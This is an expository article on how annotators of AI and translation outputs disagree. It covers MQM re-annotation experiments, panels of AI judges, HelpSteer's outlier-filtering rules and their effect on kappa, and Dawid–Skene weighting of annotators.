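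Agreement was above 80% on how much calculation a proof needs and on how easy to follow, insightful and elegant it is, but only 58.2% on conciseness. The annotators explained that the proofs were often wordy in different ways, so the verdict depended on which redundant parts they focused on. With 62 pairs, the margin of error is large, but a gap of more than 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

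HelpSteer3 predicted that annotators with similar overall assessments would find different things to improve. When Petrov and colleagues had annotators compare proofs for conciseness, noticing different passages led the annotators to disagree. A proof can have a dozen redundant passages, and an annotator who remembers three from one proof and one from the other will call the first wordier. But Petrov and colleagues didn't have annotators record their reasons for each pair in a comparable form, so this explanation rests on what the annotators said afterwards. For the same reason, the high agreement on elegance doesn't show that two people found a proof elegant because of the same step.

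For their benchmark, Petrov and colleagues measured conciseness instead of having people judge it. They had an AI model shorten each proof as much as it could without changing the argument, then compared the two lengths. This method counts redundant words throughout the proof, instead of relying on the passages a reader happens to remember. The measurement agreed with the human verdicts 59.9% of the time, about as often as the authors agreed with each other. Because the human verdicts were so inconsistent, we can't use them to tell whether the measurement is more accurate than a person.

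### Usability problems and missing complaints

Usability researchers have compared evaluators' lists of problems for decades. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, gave four evaluators the same four videotapes of people using a program. Working alone, the evaluators detected a total of 93 different problems. Only 20% of the problems appeared on all four lists, and 46% appeared on just one. Since everyone watched the same recordings, the differences between the lists can't come from what happened in the sessions.

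These figures imply that an average evaluator found about half of the 93 problems. At that rate, if all the problems had been equally easy to find, fewer than 10% would have appeared on every evaluator's list and at most about 35% on only one. Both actual figures are well above these, as one would expect if some problems were obvious and others subtle.

The evaluators agreed more on severe problems. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), Jacobsen, Hertzum and John report that 41% of the severe problems were detected by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. An extra evaluator therefore mostly finds more minor problems, but the company would still miss many severe ones if it used one evaluator instead of four.

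The percentages depend on who decides whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. In a later study, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and then match up the problems they found, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and the overall size of the effect was similar whoever did the matching. Yet individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær doubt that there is always one correct way to match them. Anyone estimating coverage for written feedback would face the same difficulty, since one annotator may write "too technical for a child" where another complains about a particular sentence.

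Matching up the lists also doesn't show whether a complaint is justified. A problem on only one list may be a subtle flaw that the other three people missed, or one person's mistake. For example, only one of the four LiveNLI annotators argued that the author had given evidence for the hunches, and that annotator seems to have misread the text. VariErr added a second round to address this, in which all four annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supported its label. Companies could do the same with written feedback, though it would require more annotation.

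A flaw that an annotator doesn't mention is harder to interpret. She may have missed it, or she may have thought it too small to write down. In VariErr, an annotator with two reasons for a label had one sentence to explain it, and LiTEx then assigned that sentence to a single category. Some annotators who seem to have noticed different things may have noticed both and written about the one that mattered more to them.

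The usability experiment gives some evidence about why evaluators leave out severe problems. After their separate analyses, the evaluators each picked the ten worst problems from the full set of 93. No problem made all four lists, so they judged severity differently even when choosing from the same set. Eleven problems made more than one list, including four that only one or two evaluators had originally detected. If just one person had detected a problem and two put it among the ten worst, at least one of them hadn't reported it when working alone. She had probably overlooked it, since people rarely leave out a problem because it is minor and then rank it among the worst. There is no such evidence for minor flaws. To learn why annotators left those out, researchers would have to point out the flaws to them or ask them to look again.

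## Controlled experiments: another person or just another look

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues at Google (2025) had professional translators mark errors in translations, then review either their own marks or a colleague's. Although translations differ from chatbot responses, these annotators highlight the exact words that are wrong, which makes it much easier to tell whether two people found the same flaw.

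### How MQM works

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert highlights each error in a translation and gives it a category, such as mistranslation, grammar or awkward style, and a severity. The score is calculated from these errors, not chosen by the annotator. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues developed at Google (*Experts, Errors, and Context*, 2021), a major error adds 5 penalty points, most minor errors add 1 and minor punctuation errors add 0.1. A translation with one major mistranslation and two awkward phrases gets 7 points, and one with no errors gets 0.

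An MQM annotation is therefore a list of flaws that a formula turns into a rating. Freitag and colleagues average the annotators' scores, so if two people each mark a different major error, the average is still 5, much like when the physicist and the teacher both gave a 3.

Their annotators had individual habits, as the NLI annotators did. For each language pair, six people split the documents about evenly. In English–German, one annotator deducted 32% fewer points than average for accuracy but marked awkward style more often, while another hardly used the awkward style category. In Chinese–English, one annotator deducted almost twice the average for fluency.

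### Reviewing one's own marks, a colleague's or a machine's

Riley and colleagues used news translations from 2023, with 247 passages for Chinese–English and 100 for English–German, each translated by 13 or more systems. Three translators annotated every document from scratch. The researchers then randomly picked one of the three to review her own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. In a third condition, translators reviewed marks from one of two automatic systems, which used GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Reviewers could delete, change or add marks, without being told where the existing marks came from.

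The table gives the results as percentages of the marks that were already there, averaged over reviewers.

| Languages | Existing marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | Own | 10.9 | 7.8 | 81.3 | 30.1 |
| Chinese–English | Colleague's | 25.3 | 12.8 | 61.9 | 59.2 |
| Chinese–English | Machine's | 28.7 | 23.3 | 48.0 | 173.8 |
| English–German | Own | 10.2 | 6.4 | 83.4 | 41.0 |
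| English–German | Colleague's | 20.9 | 11.7 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| English–German | Machine's | 24.9 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 202.1 |

Translators added many new marks to their own lists, but they added more to a colleague's, by 29.1 percentage points for Chinese–English and 13.6 for English–German. A second look by the same person produced about half as many new marks as a colleague's look in one language pair and three quarters as many in the other.

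Counting deletions narrows the gap further. For every 100 marks originally on an English–German list, there were about 131 after the original annotator reviewed it and about 134 after a colleague did. For Chinese–English, the totals were about 119 and 134.

The differences of 29.1 and 13.6 points may overstate what a second annotator usually adds. Assignment was random, and reviewers in both human arms had already annotated the same translation once, so the colleague didn't find more simply by spending more time on the text. But she had also already made her own list of errors and could copy from it any that the other person had missed. When a company hires a second annotator, that person is usually reading the text for the first time and has no such list.

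Some of the difference may also come from strictness. Suppose two annotators notice the same eight errors, but one marks all eight and the other marks only the worst four. When they swap lists, the strict one adds four marks to a list of four, or 100%, and the lenient one adds none. On average they have added 50%, although neither noticed anything the other had missed. If they had reviewed their own lists, they would have added nothing. Translators also removed a colleague's marks at least twice as often as their own, which fits this explanation. Some of the deleted marks were presumably mistakes, but others may have been errors that the reviewer considered too small to matter.

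A simpler explanation for the large additions to the machines' lists is that those lists started out short. In their first annotations, people had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. After a person reviewed a machine's list, it was about as long as one a person had made from scratch.

### Are the new marks any good?

A longer list could just contain more mistaken complaints. Riley and colleagues had no answer key, so they checked whether a review brought the marks closer to those of a translator who took no part in it. If reviewers mostly added mistakes, agreement with that translator should fall.

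They measured agreement on where the errors were with character F1, which is the number of characters both annotators highlighted divided by the average number each highlighted. A shared character counts half if the annotators disagree about the error's severity. Before any review, two translators scored between 0.31 and 0.35. If each highlighted 100 characters and they agreed on severity, about a third of those characters would be the same.

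Judging by their scores, the translators agreed 53% to 58% of the time on which of two translations was better, or that they were equally good. Guessing evenly among these three possible answers would produce 33% agreement, and correcting for this as kappa does gives 0.29 to 0.36. By comparison, two people who each highlighted a random tenth of the text would have a character F1 of only 0.1. So the translators did agree more often on which translation was better than on which words to highlight, but much of the apparent gap comes from measuring the two on different scales.

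Measured agreement also depends on what counts as a match. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.51 between human annotators on the 2023 data when any overlap between two highlighted passages counted. When the severity also had to match, F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. As in the usability experiments, people were more likely to find the same flaws when the flaws were serious.

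After the reviews, agreement with an outside translator rose in both human arms. Averaged over the two language pairs, character F1 rose by 0.018 when annotators reviewed their own marks and by 0.028 when a colleague reviewed them. Agreement on which translation was better rose by 0.019 and 0.029. A second look by the same person therefore raised agreement about two thirds as much as a colleague's review did. The differences are small, and in one of the four comparisons of F1 the annotator's own review helped more. Agreement with the outside translator is still better evidence than the number of marks, because mistaken complaints don't usually match what a third person found.

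### The same person on another day

Translators who could see their own marks kept more than 80% of them, but annotators who start again without seeing their earlier marks repeat far fewer. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), MQM annotators repeated the same English–German task after two months. Only 29.3% of the errors they marked the second time overlapped with errors they had marked the first time, and 8.4% also had the same severity and subcategory. An annotator's list therefore includes only some of the errors she might notice.

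These annotators may not have been very thorough. They marked about one error for every two passages, while those who had annotated the same translations for the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) marked more than three per passage. Their marks overlapped more with the WMT annotators' marks (50.2%) than with their own earlier ones, but the WMT annotators marked more than six times as many errors, which makes overlap more likely.

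It is unclear whether two people's ratings differ more than one person's repeated ratings. Kocmi and colleagues also tested a simpler scheme, in which annotators mark errors and then choose a score from 0 to 100. Scores from two different groups had a correlation of 0.48, and scores from the same people two months apart had a correlation of 0.40, so changing the annotator did not make the scores less consistent. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for the same translation differed more between two people, by about 13 to 20 points on average, than between one person's two attempts, by about 6 to 14. But annotators saw the repeated translations within the same project and could go back to earlier screens, so some may have remembered their earlier scores.

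People are inconsistent about chatbot responses too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people labeled their preferences again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. If the second set of labels had come from ten other people, a reader could easily have mistaken this inconsistency for a difference in taste.

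A second look can also increase agreement between annotators. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.68, whereas no two annotators' original scores for these texts had a correlation above 0.24. Some of the texts had original scores more than 50 points apart, and gaps this extreme tend to shrink on a second measurement. Even so, the two annotators' new scores agreed better with each other than with either person's old scores.

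How thorough an annotation is can matter more than who does it or how many times it is repeated. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), skilled professional translators following a new procedure found 90% of the errors that the WMT annotators had marked, while the WMT annotators had found only 21% of the errors that the translators marked. Because both the people and the procedure changed, the comparison can't separate the effects of skill and care, but one thorough annotator evidently found far more errors than a less thorough one.

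### A panel of 32 AI judges

With AI judges, researchers can separate the effect of a second look from the effect of a second judge by running the same model again with no memory of the first run. Jung and Na, of the company MPhora, included this control in their study of 32 AI judges. The judges all used the same model, but each had a different detailed persona, with a job, a personality and a level of expertise. Each judge talked to a chatbot about each of 15 tasks and noted any issues it found, and each conversation received a score.

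The reliability of the average score rose from 0.29 with one judge to 0.93 with 32, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Jung and Na then merged issues that were similar in meaning and found that the number of distinct ones grew roughly as

findings = 7.8 × N^0.69

where N is the number of judges. Doubling the panel therefore produced about 61% more findings each time, even when the score was hardly changing any more. The exponent depends on how similar two issues must be before they count as one, and ranged from 0.47 to 0.90 across the thresholds that Jung and Na tried.

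They then removed the personas and ran 32 identical judges on the same tasks. With more judges, reliability rose from 0.30 to 0.93, and the number of findings grew with an exponent of 0.67. The curves had nearly the same shape as with personas, so that shape doesn't depend on differences between the judges.

In a smaller test on three tasks, judges with detailed personas reported 13.2 issues per conversation, compared with 9.0 for simple personas and 8.6 for none. But running one judge eight times produced 12.8, almost as many as eight different personas. The counts include duplicates across judges, so they don't show which panel found more distinct issues. They suggest that a detailed persona makes a judge report more issues, whether or not the other judges share it.

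The personas also behaved less like individuals than human annotators do. Differences between judges explained only 0.3% of the variation in scores in the main experiment. When all 32 judges repeated one task, their new scores barely correlated with their old ones.

Each judge held its own conversation, so none of this measures feedback on one fixed response. For example, a judge playing an expert might give the chatbot a precise error code and the chatbot might ignore it, a failure that a judge playing a novice would never see.

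On fixed items, extra AI judges seem to add much less. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label the same items in three language-inference datasets. The models' combined labels matched the distribution of human labels only about as well as labels from two to four randomly chosen people would. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than about four people. Labels can't show how many different flaws the models would have named, but these results suggest that much of the growth in Jung and Na's findings came from the variety of the conversations.

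### Independent or sequential annotation

A company can collect two people's judgements of a response independently or sequentially. In independent annotation, each person starts from the unmarked response. In sequential annotation, the second person edits what the first wrote, as Google's reviewers did.

In sequential annotation, the second person doesn't have to mark the obvious flaws again, so she can look for ones that were missed. She can also delete mistaken complaints, and the company gets a single list without having to work out which descriptions refer to the same flaw. The first set of marks can come from a machine. In Riley and colleagues' experiment, reviewing a machine's marks took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German, and it generally improved agreement with the human-reviewed annotations.

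The benefit from a machine's marks depends on how thorough the people are. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), annotators working alone marked only 0.45 errors per passage. Those who started from a GPT-4 system's marks ended up with 1.63, but most of the increase came from the machine, which had marked 1.51 by itself. The assisted annotators still paid attention. When the researchers inserted nonsense into a translation and the machine left it unmarked, assisted annotators caught it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without help.

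The danger is anchoring, in which people's judgements drift toward whatever they see first. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested this with trained students who labelled the grammar of 360 sentences. When people had written and reviewed the reference labels, two programs that do the same task each matched about 82% of them. When people made the reference labels by correcting the first program's output, that program matched 89% and the other 85%. Starting from the second program's output put that one ahead. Where the reference labels differed, independent judges preferred the fully human ones 57% to 64% of the time, so correcting a program's output had left some of its mistakes in place.

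Riley and colleagues looked for the same problem by planting false errors in one document per language pair. They highlighted one or two random words that none of the three translators had marked and labelled them as major errors. They expected reviewers to keep almost none of these. On average, reviewers kept 12.8% unchanged for Chinese–English and 24.8% for English–German. The median reviewers kept 8.8% and 13.5%, but one English–German translator kept 78.8%. That translator would probably leave most of the mistakes in a colleague's list uncorrected.

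A reviewer can also delete a comment that identifies a real flaw. If the physicist edited the teacher's comments on the blue sky answer, she might remove his complaint about the fourth power because what the answer says about it is correct. The final list would then contain fewer flaws than the two had found between them.

Agreement between people who edit the same list means little, since they may agree only because they left the same marks alone. In Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan's experiment, the correlation between scores calculated from two annotators' marks rose from 0.33 to 0.67 with the machine's help, largely because both annotators had started from the same marks. A company also can't use the overlap between a first list and an edited version of it to estimate how many flaws remain, because that estimate requires two separate searches.

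Independent annotation avoids these problems, but it can make a second annotator look more useful than she is. Her new marks may include unchecked mistakes and flaws that the first annotator would have found on another day. To separate the effect of another person from that of another look, the company also needs the same person to annotate some responses twice.

Independent labeling and review can also be combined. Berzak and colleagues had two people label each of 300 sentences independently, then gave each version to a different reviewer. Agreement between the versions rose from 88.3% to 90.3%, and copying can't explain the rise because neither reviewer saw the other version. Google's translators did something similar with fewer people by annotating alone and then swapping annotations. A company that does this can measure overlap on the original lists and train on the reviewed ones, but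 it pays for four readings. Riley and colleagues didn't test whether two more independent annotators would have been a better use of the money.

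## How datasets collect and combine several judgements

Three to five people independently annotate each item in NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets and in MultiPref, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI. The HelpSteer teams discard the judgements that differ most from the rest, while MultiPref keeps every judgement.

### The HelpSteer rule step by step

In the original HelpSteer dataset, one annotator rated each response. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used at least three, because early tests had suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and on four other qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. If the three helpfulness ratings spanned more than two points, two more people rated the response. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average, so about one in five needed the extra two.

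Wang and colleagues then kept the three ratings that agreed most. If those spanned more than two points, they dropped the prompt and both its responses, which removed about 10% of the data. Conference slides on the dataset by Wang, Dong and colleagues illustrate the reasoning. Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 have a mean of 0.8, but the three that agree most are all 0, so the response gets a 0. If the three closest ratings are 1, 2 and 4, the response is too uncertain to keep.

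Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, applied the same rule to preference labels. Their scale runs from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better) and has no option for a tie, though annotators can say that neither response is valid. The procedure has five steps:

1. Three to five people label the pair independently.
2. The developers keep the three most similar labels.
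3. They drop the pair if these three labels span more than two points.
4. They average the three labels and round to the nearest whole number.
5. If the result is 0, they leave the pair out of training.

Step 3 removed about 10% of the pairs and step 5 removed 22% of the remainder, which left 7,118.

Suppose five annotators give a pair the labels +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2. The three most similar are +2, +2 and +1, which average 1.67 and round to +2. The dataset therefore records a fairly strong preference for Response 2, even though two of the five annotators preferred Response 1. The mean of all five labels is 0.4, which would have rounded to 0 and kept the pair out of training.

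The rule is less strict with five annotators than with three. Because there is no tie option, at least three of five labels must favour the same response, and labels on the same side never differ by more than two points. Step 3 therefore can't remove a pair with five labels, however divided the annotators are. Wang and colleagues' example of a pair they would drop has only four labels: −3, −1, 2 and 3. With a fifth label of −2, the rule would have kept −3, −2 and −1 and recorded Response 1 as better. With a fifth label of +2, it would have kept 2, 2 and 3 and recorded Response 2 as better. In both cases one person would have decided the result, and the three labels kept would all favour the same response.

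### When the outlier is right

Suppose the two responses in the 3–2 example explain how to take a medicine, and Response 2 gives a dangerously high dose. Only the annotator who chose −2 checked the dose. The rule discards that label together with the reason for it, and the reward model learns to prefer the response with the wrong dose. The other four annotators might well have changed their minds if someone had told them about the dose.

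The rule exists because Wang and colleagues inspected early HelpSteer3 feedback and found that outliers tended to be mistaken. Their typical outlier is an annotator who rates a response slightly helpful when four others rate it perfectly helpful. They don't report how often outliers were right, and even if only a small share were, those annotators could have spotted many real errors.

For example, suppose 30% of responses contain a serious factual error. Each annotator notices such an error 40% of the time, and wrongly reports one in 5% of the responses that have none. If exactly one of five annotators reports an error, the probability that it is real is about 35%. Such outliers would be mistaken in nearly two thirds of cases, as Wang and colleagues' inspection suggests, but a company that ignored them all would miss a real error in the rest. Of the real errors that at least one annotator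 noticed, 28% would have been noticed by only one.

Whether to trust an outlier also depends on which side of the other ratings it falls. In the slides' example, four people gave a 0 and one gave a 4, so that person probably overlooked something that everyone else saw. When four people give a 4 and one gives a 1, that person may have found something that the others missed. The rule removes the outlier in both cases. A company could keep removing lone high ratings but ask someone to check the reason for a lone low one, which is quick if the complaint is about a date or a dose.

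Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They think a large disagreement usually means that at least one person missed or misread something important. That is a good reason to distrust the average, but the people who made the mistake can easily be in the majority.

Scale AI, which supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. This could exclude an annotator who checks facts that most people skip. Wang and colleagues and Scale AI together excluded about half of all annotations. Discarding two of the five ratings for a fifth of the responses, and then 10% of the data, would remove only about a fifth of the annotations, so most of the exclusions probably came from Scale AI's quality checks.

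### Why agreement looks so high after filtering

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected labels from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They followed the earlier procedure but also removed any pair that even one annotator had called invalid. The released dataset has 40,476 pairs and a weighted kappa of 0.89. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more heavily, with a four-point gap counting four times as much as a two-point gap.

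The kappa of 0.89 covers only the labels left after applying a rule designed to remove disagreement, so it is weaker evidence of close agreement than a kappa that high would normally be. Wang and colleagues attribute the figure partly to this filtering, and also to strict recruitment and quality control.

Filtering can produce a high kappa even when annotators agree only by chance. Suppose three people ignore the responses and each pick one of the six labels at random. Their kappa is 0, but if the company keeps only the pairs on which all three labels fall within two points of each other, 28% remain. Among those, the weighted kappa is about 0.83, or 0.76 if −1 and +1 count as one point apart instead of two.

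The real annotators did far better. About 90% of the pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference passed the same test, but agreement between annotators was much lower before filtering. The table gives the figures the two HelpSteer2 papers report at each stage.

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings at the start | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, after clearer guidelines, quality checks and keeping the closest three | 0.706 |
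| HelpSteer2, after dropping the most disputed responses | 0.791 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, all labels | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after keeping the closest three and dropping disputed pairs | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, after leaving out pairs with an overall label of 0 | 0.878 |

The rise from 0.489 to 0.878 didn't require any annotator to change a label. Some of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 probably came from better annotation, because the team clarified how the guidelines applied to unusual cases, but some came from discarding outliers.

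The final step guarantees that every training pair looks unanimous about which response is better, though the remaining annotators may disagree about how much better it is. Three labels split between the two responses can pass the two-point test only if each is −1 or +1, and their average then rounds to 0.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a weighted kappa of 0.389 for the unfiltered HelpSteer2 annotations. They calculated each preference by subtracting one response's rating from the other's. This combines the noise in both ratings, so the kappa should be somewhat lower than if annotators had compared the responses directly. MultiPref's annotators did compare responses directly, but the kappa there was 0.268.

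Kappa also depends on how extreme the labels are. In HelpSteer3-Preference it was 0.896 for general questions and 0.857 for questions in languages other than English. The annotators for the general questions chose "better" or "much better" more often, perhaps because a different vendor had trained them. The spread of the labels suggests that the typical gap between two annotators' labels was about the same in both groups. That gap lowered kappa less for the general questions because their labels were spread more widely across the scale.

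### Written feedback and edits in HelpSteer3

In HelpSteer3, each annotator explains their verdict on a response in 2 to 10 sentences, beginning with whether the response is not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. They judge both responses to a prompt before finalising their comments, so that they don't penalise one harshly for a small problem. They may look up facts online but may not use language models. More than 7,000 people from over 80 countries took part, and those who judged science or programming questions needed relevant qualifications. The dataset contains feedback on 81,642 responses.

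The guidelines also reminded annotators of flaws they might miss. In programming tasks, for instance, annotators were encouraged to say whether the code had enough explanatory comments and followed good style. Such reminders can make each person's search more thorough without adding another annotator.

The filter keeps or drops comments based on the overall verdict, not on whether they are correct. A record on NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* dataset page shows the consequences. A user asked for a program that reverses the words in a sentence, reverses the letters in each word, and then inserts the first letter of each word between its letters. The user said the program could assume at most 20 words.

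All three annotators rated one of the responses partially helpful and noticed that it didn't insert the letters properly. One complained that the explanation was too long, although the other two praised it. Here the extra annotators mostly confirmed the main flaw. Two annotators also made the same unjustified complaint, that the program didn't check for the 20-word limit, which the user had said it could assume.

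The code in the other response made a subtler mistake, inserting the first letter of the reversed word instead of the original word. The annotators called this response partially, slightly and mostly helpful. The one who said "slightly" claimed that the code failed to reverse anything or enforce the word limit, when it did both. These verdicts span only two steps on the scale, so the dataset kept all three comments, including the false claims. If that annotator had written the same comment but called the response "not helpful", the verdicts would have spanned three steps and failed the test.

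The same pair of responses appears in the preference data, where annotators had to justify their choice in one or two sentences. All three preferred the same response, but none named the missing step. One wrote only that the losing response had missed part of the requirement. NVIDIA chose this record as an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a short justification may add little to the label.

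An annotator from a separate group then sees the three remaining comments together, revises the response and summarises the changes. Wang and colleagues leave out responses that most annotators found perfectly helpful, since there is little to improve, and those that most found not helpful, since they would need to be rewritten from scratch.

At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought was wrong. The researchers inspected these disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often. The researchers suspected that editors had an incentive to overlook serious problems, because fixing them takes more work. Edits that ignored the feedback shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed it lengthened them slightly. The researchers had the tasks redone and used the bad edits as examples of what to avoid.

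The team also had a language model compare each comment with the editor's summary and removed comments that the summary didn't address. The final set contains 14,461 edited responses, with an average of 2.3 comments each. A flaw that one person noticed can therefore drop out of the data if the annotator's verdict was too unusual, the editor ignored the flaw, or the language model failed to recognise the change.

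One annotator's comment can still determine the edit. In another example, a user typed only "Tourism marriage" and the model described destination weddings at length. One annotator found the response perfectly helpful, and another called it mostly helpful without suggesting any improvement. The third also called it mostly helpful, but said some points were too generic and singled out one about "unique experiences". The editor removed that point and changed nothing else. Whether the point was a flaw is partly a matter of taste, but the pipeline works the same way for a factual error.

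### Majority votes, averages and keeping every label

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses with four labels each. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), two of the annotators are experts and two are crowdworkers. Annotators can call a tie, or say whether the response they prefer is clearly or only slightly better. Four votes can split evenly and leave no majority, but a dataset that keeps every label doesn't have to pick a winner.

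Keeping each annotator's judgement also lets researchers change how they combine the judgements later. A company that stores only the majority label can't try a different rule or find out whether the experts disagreed with the crowdworkers. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 only because its creators still had the individual annotations, which they had previously released only in combined form. Some of those disagreements reflect different tastes, so even a perfect rule for finding mistakes wouldn't settle them.

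The rules produce quite different training data from the same labels. The table applies them to the earlier example, where the labels were +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2 and only the person who chose −2 noticed the wrong dose.

| Rule | Result | Effect of the label from the person who noticed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Response 2 wins, 3–2 | None, because the majority outvotes it |
| Mean | +0.4 | Lowers the mean from +1 to +0.4 |
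| Every label kept | Three labels for Response 2, two for Response 1 | Remains as one label in five |
| HelpSteer rule | +2 | None, because the rule discards it |

A flaw that only one person noticed affects a majority vote only if the others are evenly divided, but it always affects a mean. A careless label affects the mean too. If the −2 had come from someone who misread the question, it would have lowered the mean by the same amount.

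Keeping every label also changes the reward difference that a Bradley–Terry reward model is trained to produce. If the company trains on all five labels from the example as separate data points, the penalty for that pair is smallest when the model gives Response 2 a 60% chance of winning, which requires a reward difference of about 0.41. If it trains only on the majority verdict, the penalty keeps falling as the difference grows. Kaufmann and colleagues also use agreement between annotators as evidence of how strong a preference is. The HelpSteer rule mostly removes this information.

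None of these rules preserves the reason for a label. If the company keeps all five labels but no comments, it knows that two people preferred Response 1, but not that one of them had found a dangerous dose.

### Weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy

A company might prefer to trust an annotator who disagrees with the others when that person is usually right. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to do this even if nobody knows the right answers. Their method estimates the answers and each annotator's accuracy at the same time, from how annotators agree across many items.

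Suppose the company asks several annotators whether each response contains a serious factual error. Every annotator has two unknown rates, which are how often they report an error when there is one and how often they report one when there isn't. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates them as follows:

1. Guess which responses contain an error, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and calculate each annotator's two rates and the overall share of responses with an error. This is the M-step.
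3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each response contains an error. This is the E-step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

From the second round on, the guesses are probabilities. A response with a 75% chance of containing an error counts as three quarters of a response with an error and one quarter of a response without one. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula for the E-step, which in words is

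P(truth is k) ∝ π_k × (the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave if the truth were k, multiplied together)

where π_k is the overall share of items whose true label is k.

For example, suppose the algorithm settles on an error in 30% of responses. It estimates that annotators A and B report 40% of real errors, that C reports 90%, and that all three raise a false alarm on 5% of the other responses. For one response, only C reports an error. The two possibilities then have these weights:

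error: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.097

no error: 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.032

The probability of an error is 0.097 / (0.097 + 0.032), or about 75%. A majority vote would have concluded that there was none.

C's skill is only part of the reason. If C were no better than A and B, the probability would still be 58%, because people who overlook most errors provide little evidence when they report none. An annotator who says a response is fine may not have checked it. A majority vote counts that judgement as strongly as a report of a specific mistake.

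*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared Dawid–Skene with a majority vote using simulated annotators. Dawid–Skene recovered the true labels 6 to 7 percentage points more often when three, five or seven annotators judged each item. The advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false ones, as is usual with subtle flaws. The gain came mainly from estimating different kinds of mistake separately, as giving each annotator a single weight for overall accuracy barely improved on a majority vote.

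The simulated annotators made their mistakes independently, so these gains may be larger than a company would see. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) also states that it assumes independent errors when it uses the method to combine labels from two AI models. If most annotators miss the same kind of error, the algorithm may treat those errors as absent. It would then count correct reports of them as false alarms and give less weight to the annotator who keeps making those reports.

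Trusted answers for some items can correct this. The GitHub study started its estimates from 400 items that people had already labelled. In *VGGSounder* (2025), a dataset of sounds and images in videos, the researchers fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used it to set each annotator's starting accuracy. They also gave their own experts a high starting accuracy because they had no record yet. Trusted answers help only if the people who produced them didn't share the blind spot.

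The method also needs enough judgements from each person. According to Zhang and colleagues, annotators labelled about 75 examples each on average in HelpSteer2 and 225 in MultiPref. Suppose 30% of those examples contained an error and an annotator noticed 40% of the errors. An estimate of that annotator's detection rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points in HelpSteer2 and 6 in MultiPref, even if the company knew all the right answers. In HelpSteer2, few annotators judged the same sets of items, which makes them harder to compare.

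Nor is accuracy always a fixed property of a person. The physicist who judged the answer about the blue sky would be reliable about Newton and less so about what suits a seven-year-old, but Dawid–Skene would give her one set of rates for both. An extension called GLAD lets accuracy depend on the difficulty of the item. It sets the probability of a correct label at

1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. Someone with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, but only 60% of the time on one with β = 0.2. This still wouldn't capture the difference between the physicist and the teacher, because GLAD ranks all items on a single scale of difficulty and all annotators on a single scale of ability.

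Both methods also assume that every item has one true label. If annotators disagree because some prefer short answers and others prefer long ones, the algorithm will treat the smaller group as less accurate. The assumption is reasonable for factual errors, but the algorithm still produces only a label. Even when it chooses the label given by the one annotator who noticed the wrong dose, a feedback model needs that annotator's comment to learn what was wrong.

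## Analyses of disagreement: mistakes, missed flaws or different tastes

When four annotators prefer one response and a fifth prefers the other, the fifth may have clicked the wrong button, noticed a flaw that the others missed, or wanted a different kind of answer. The label is the same in all three cases, but a company would want to discard it in the first and act on it in the second. In the third, the company has learned that users will probably disagree too.

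### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues studied the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that the HelpSteer2 filter had removed. They counted preferences as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This happened in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, consistent with the low kappas of the unfiltered labels. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

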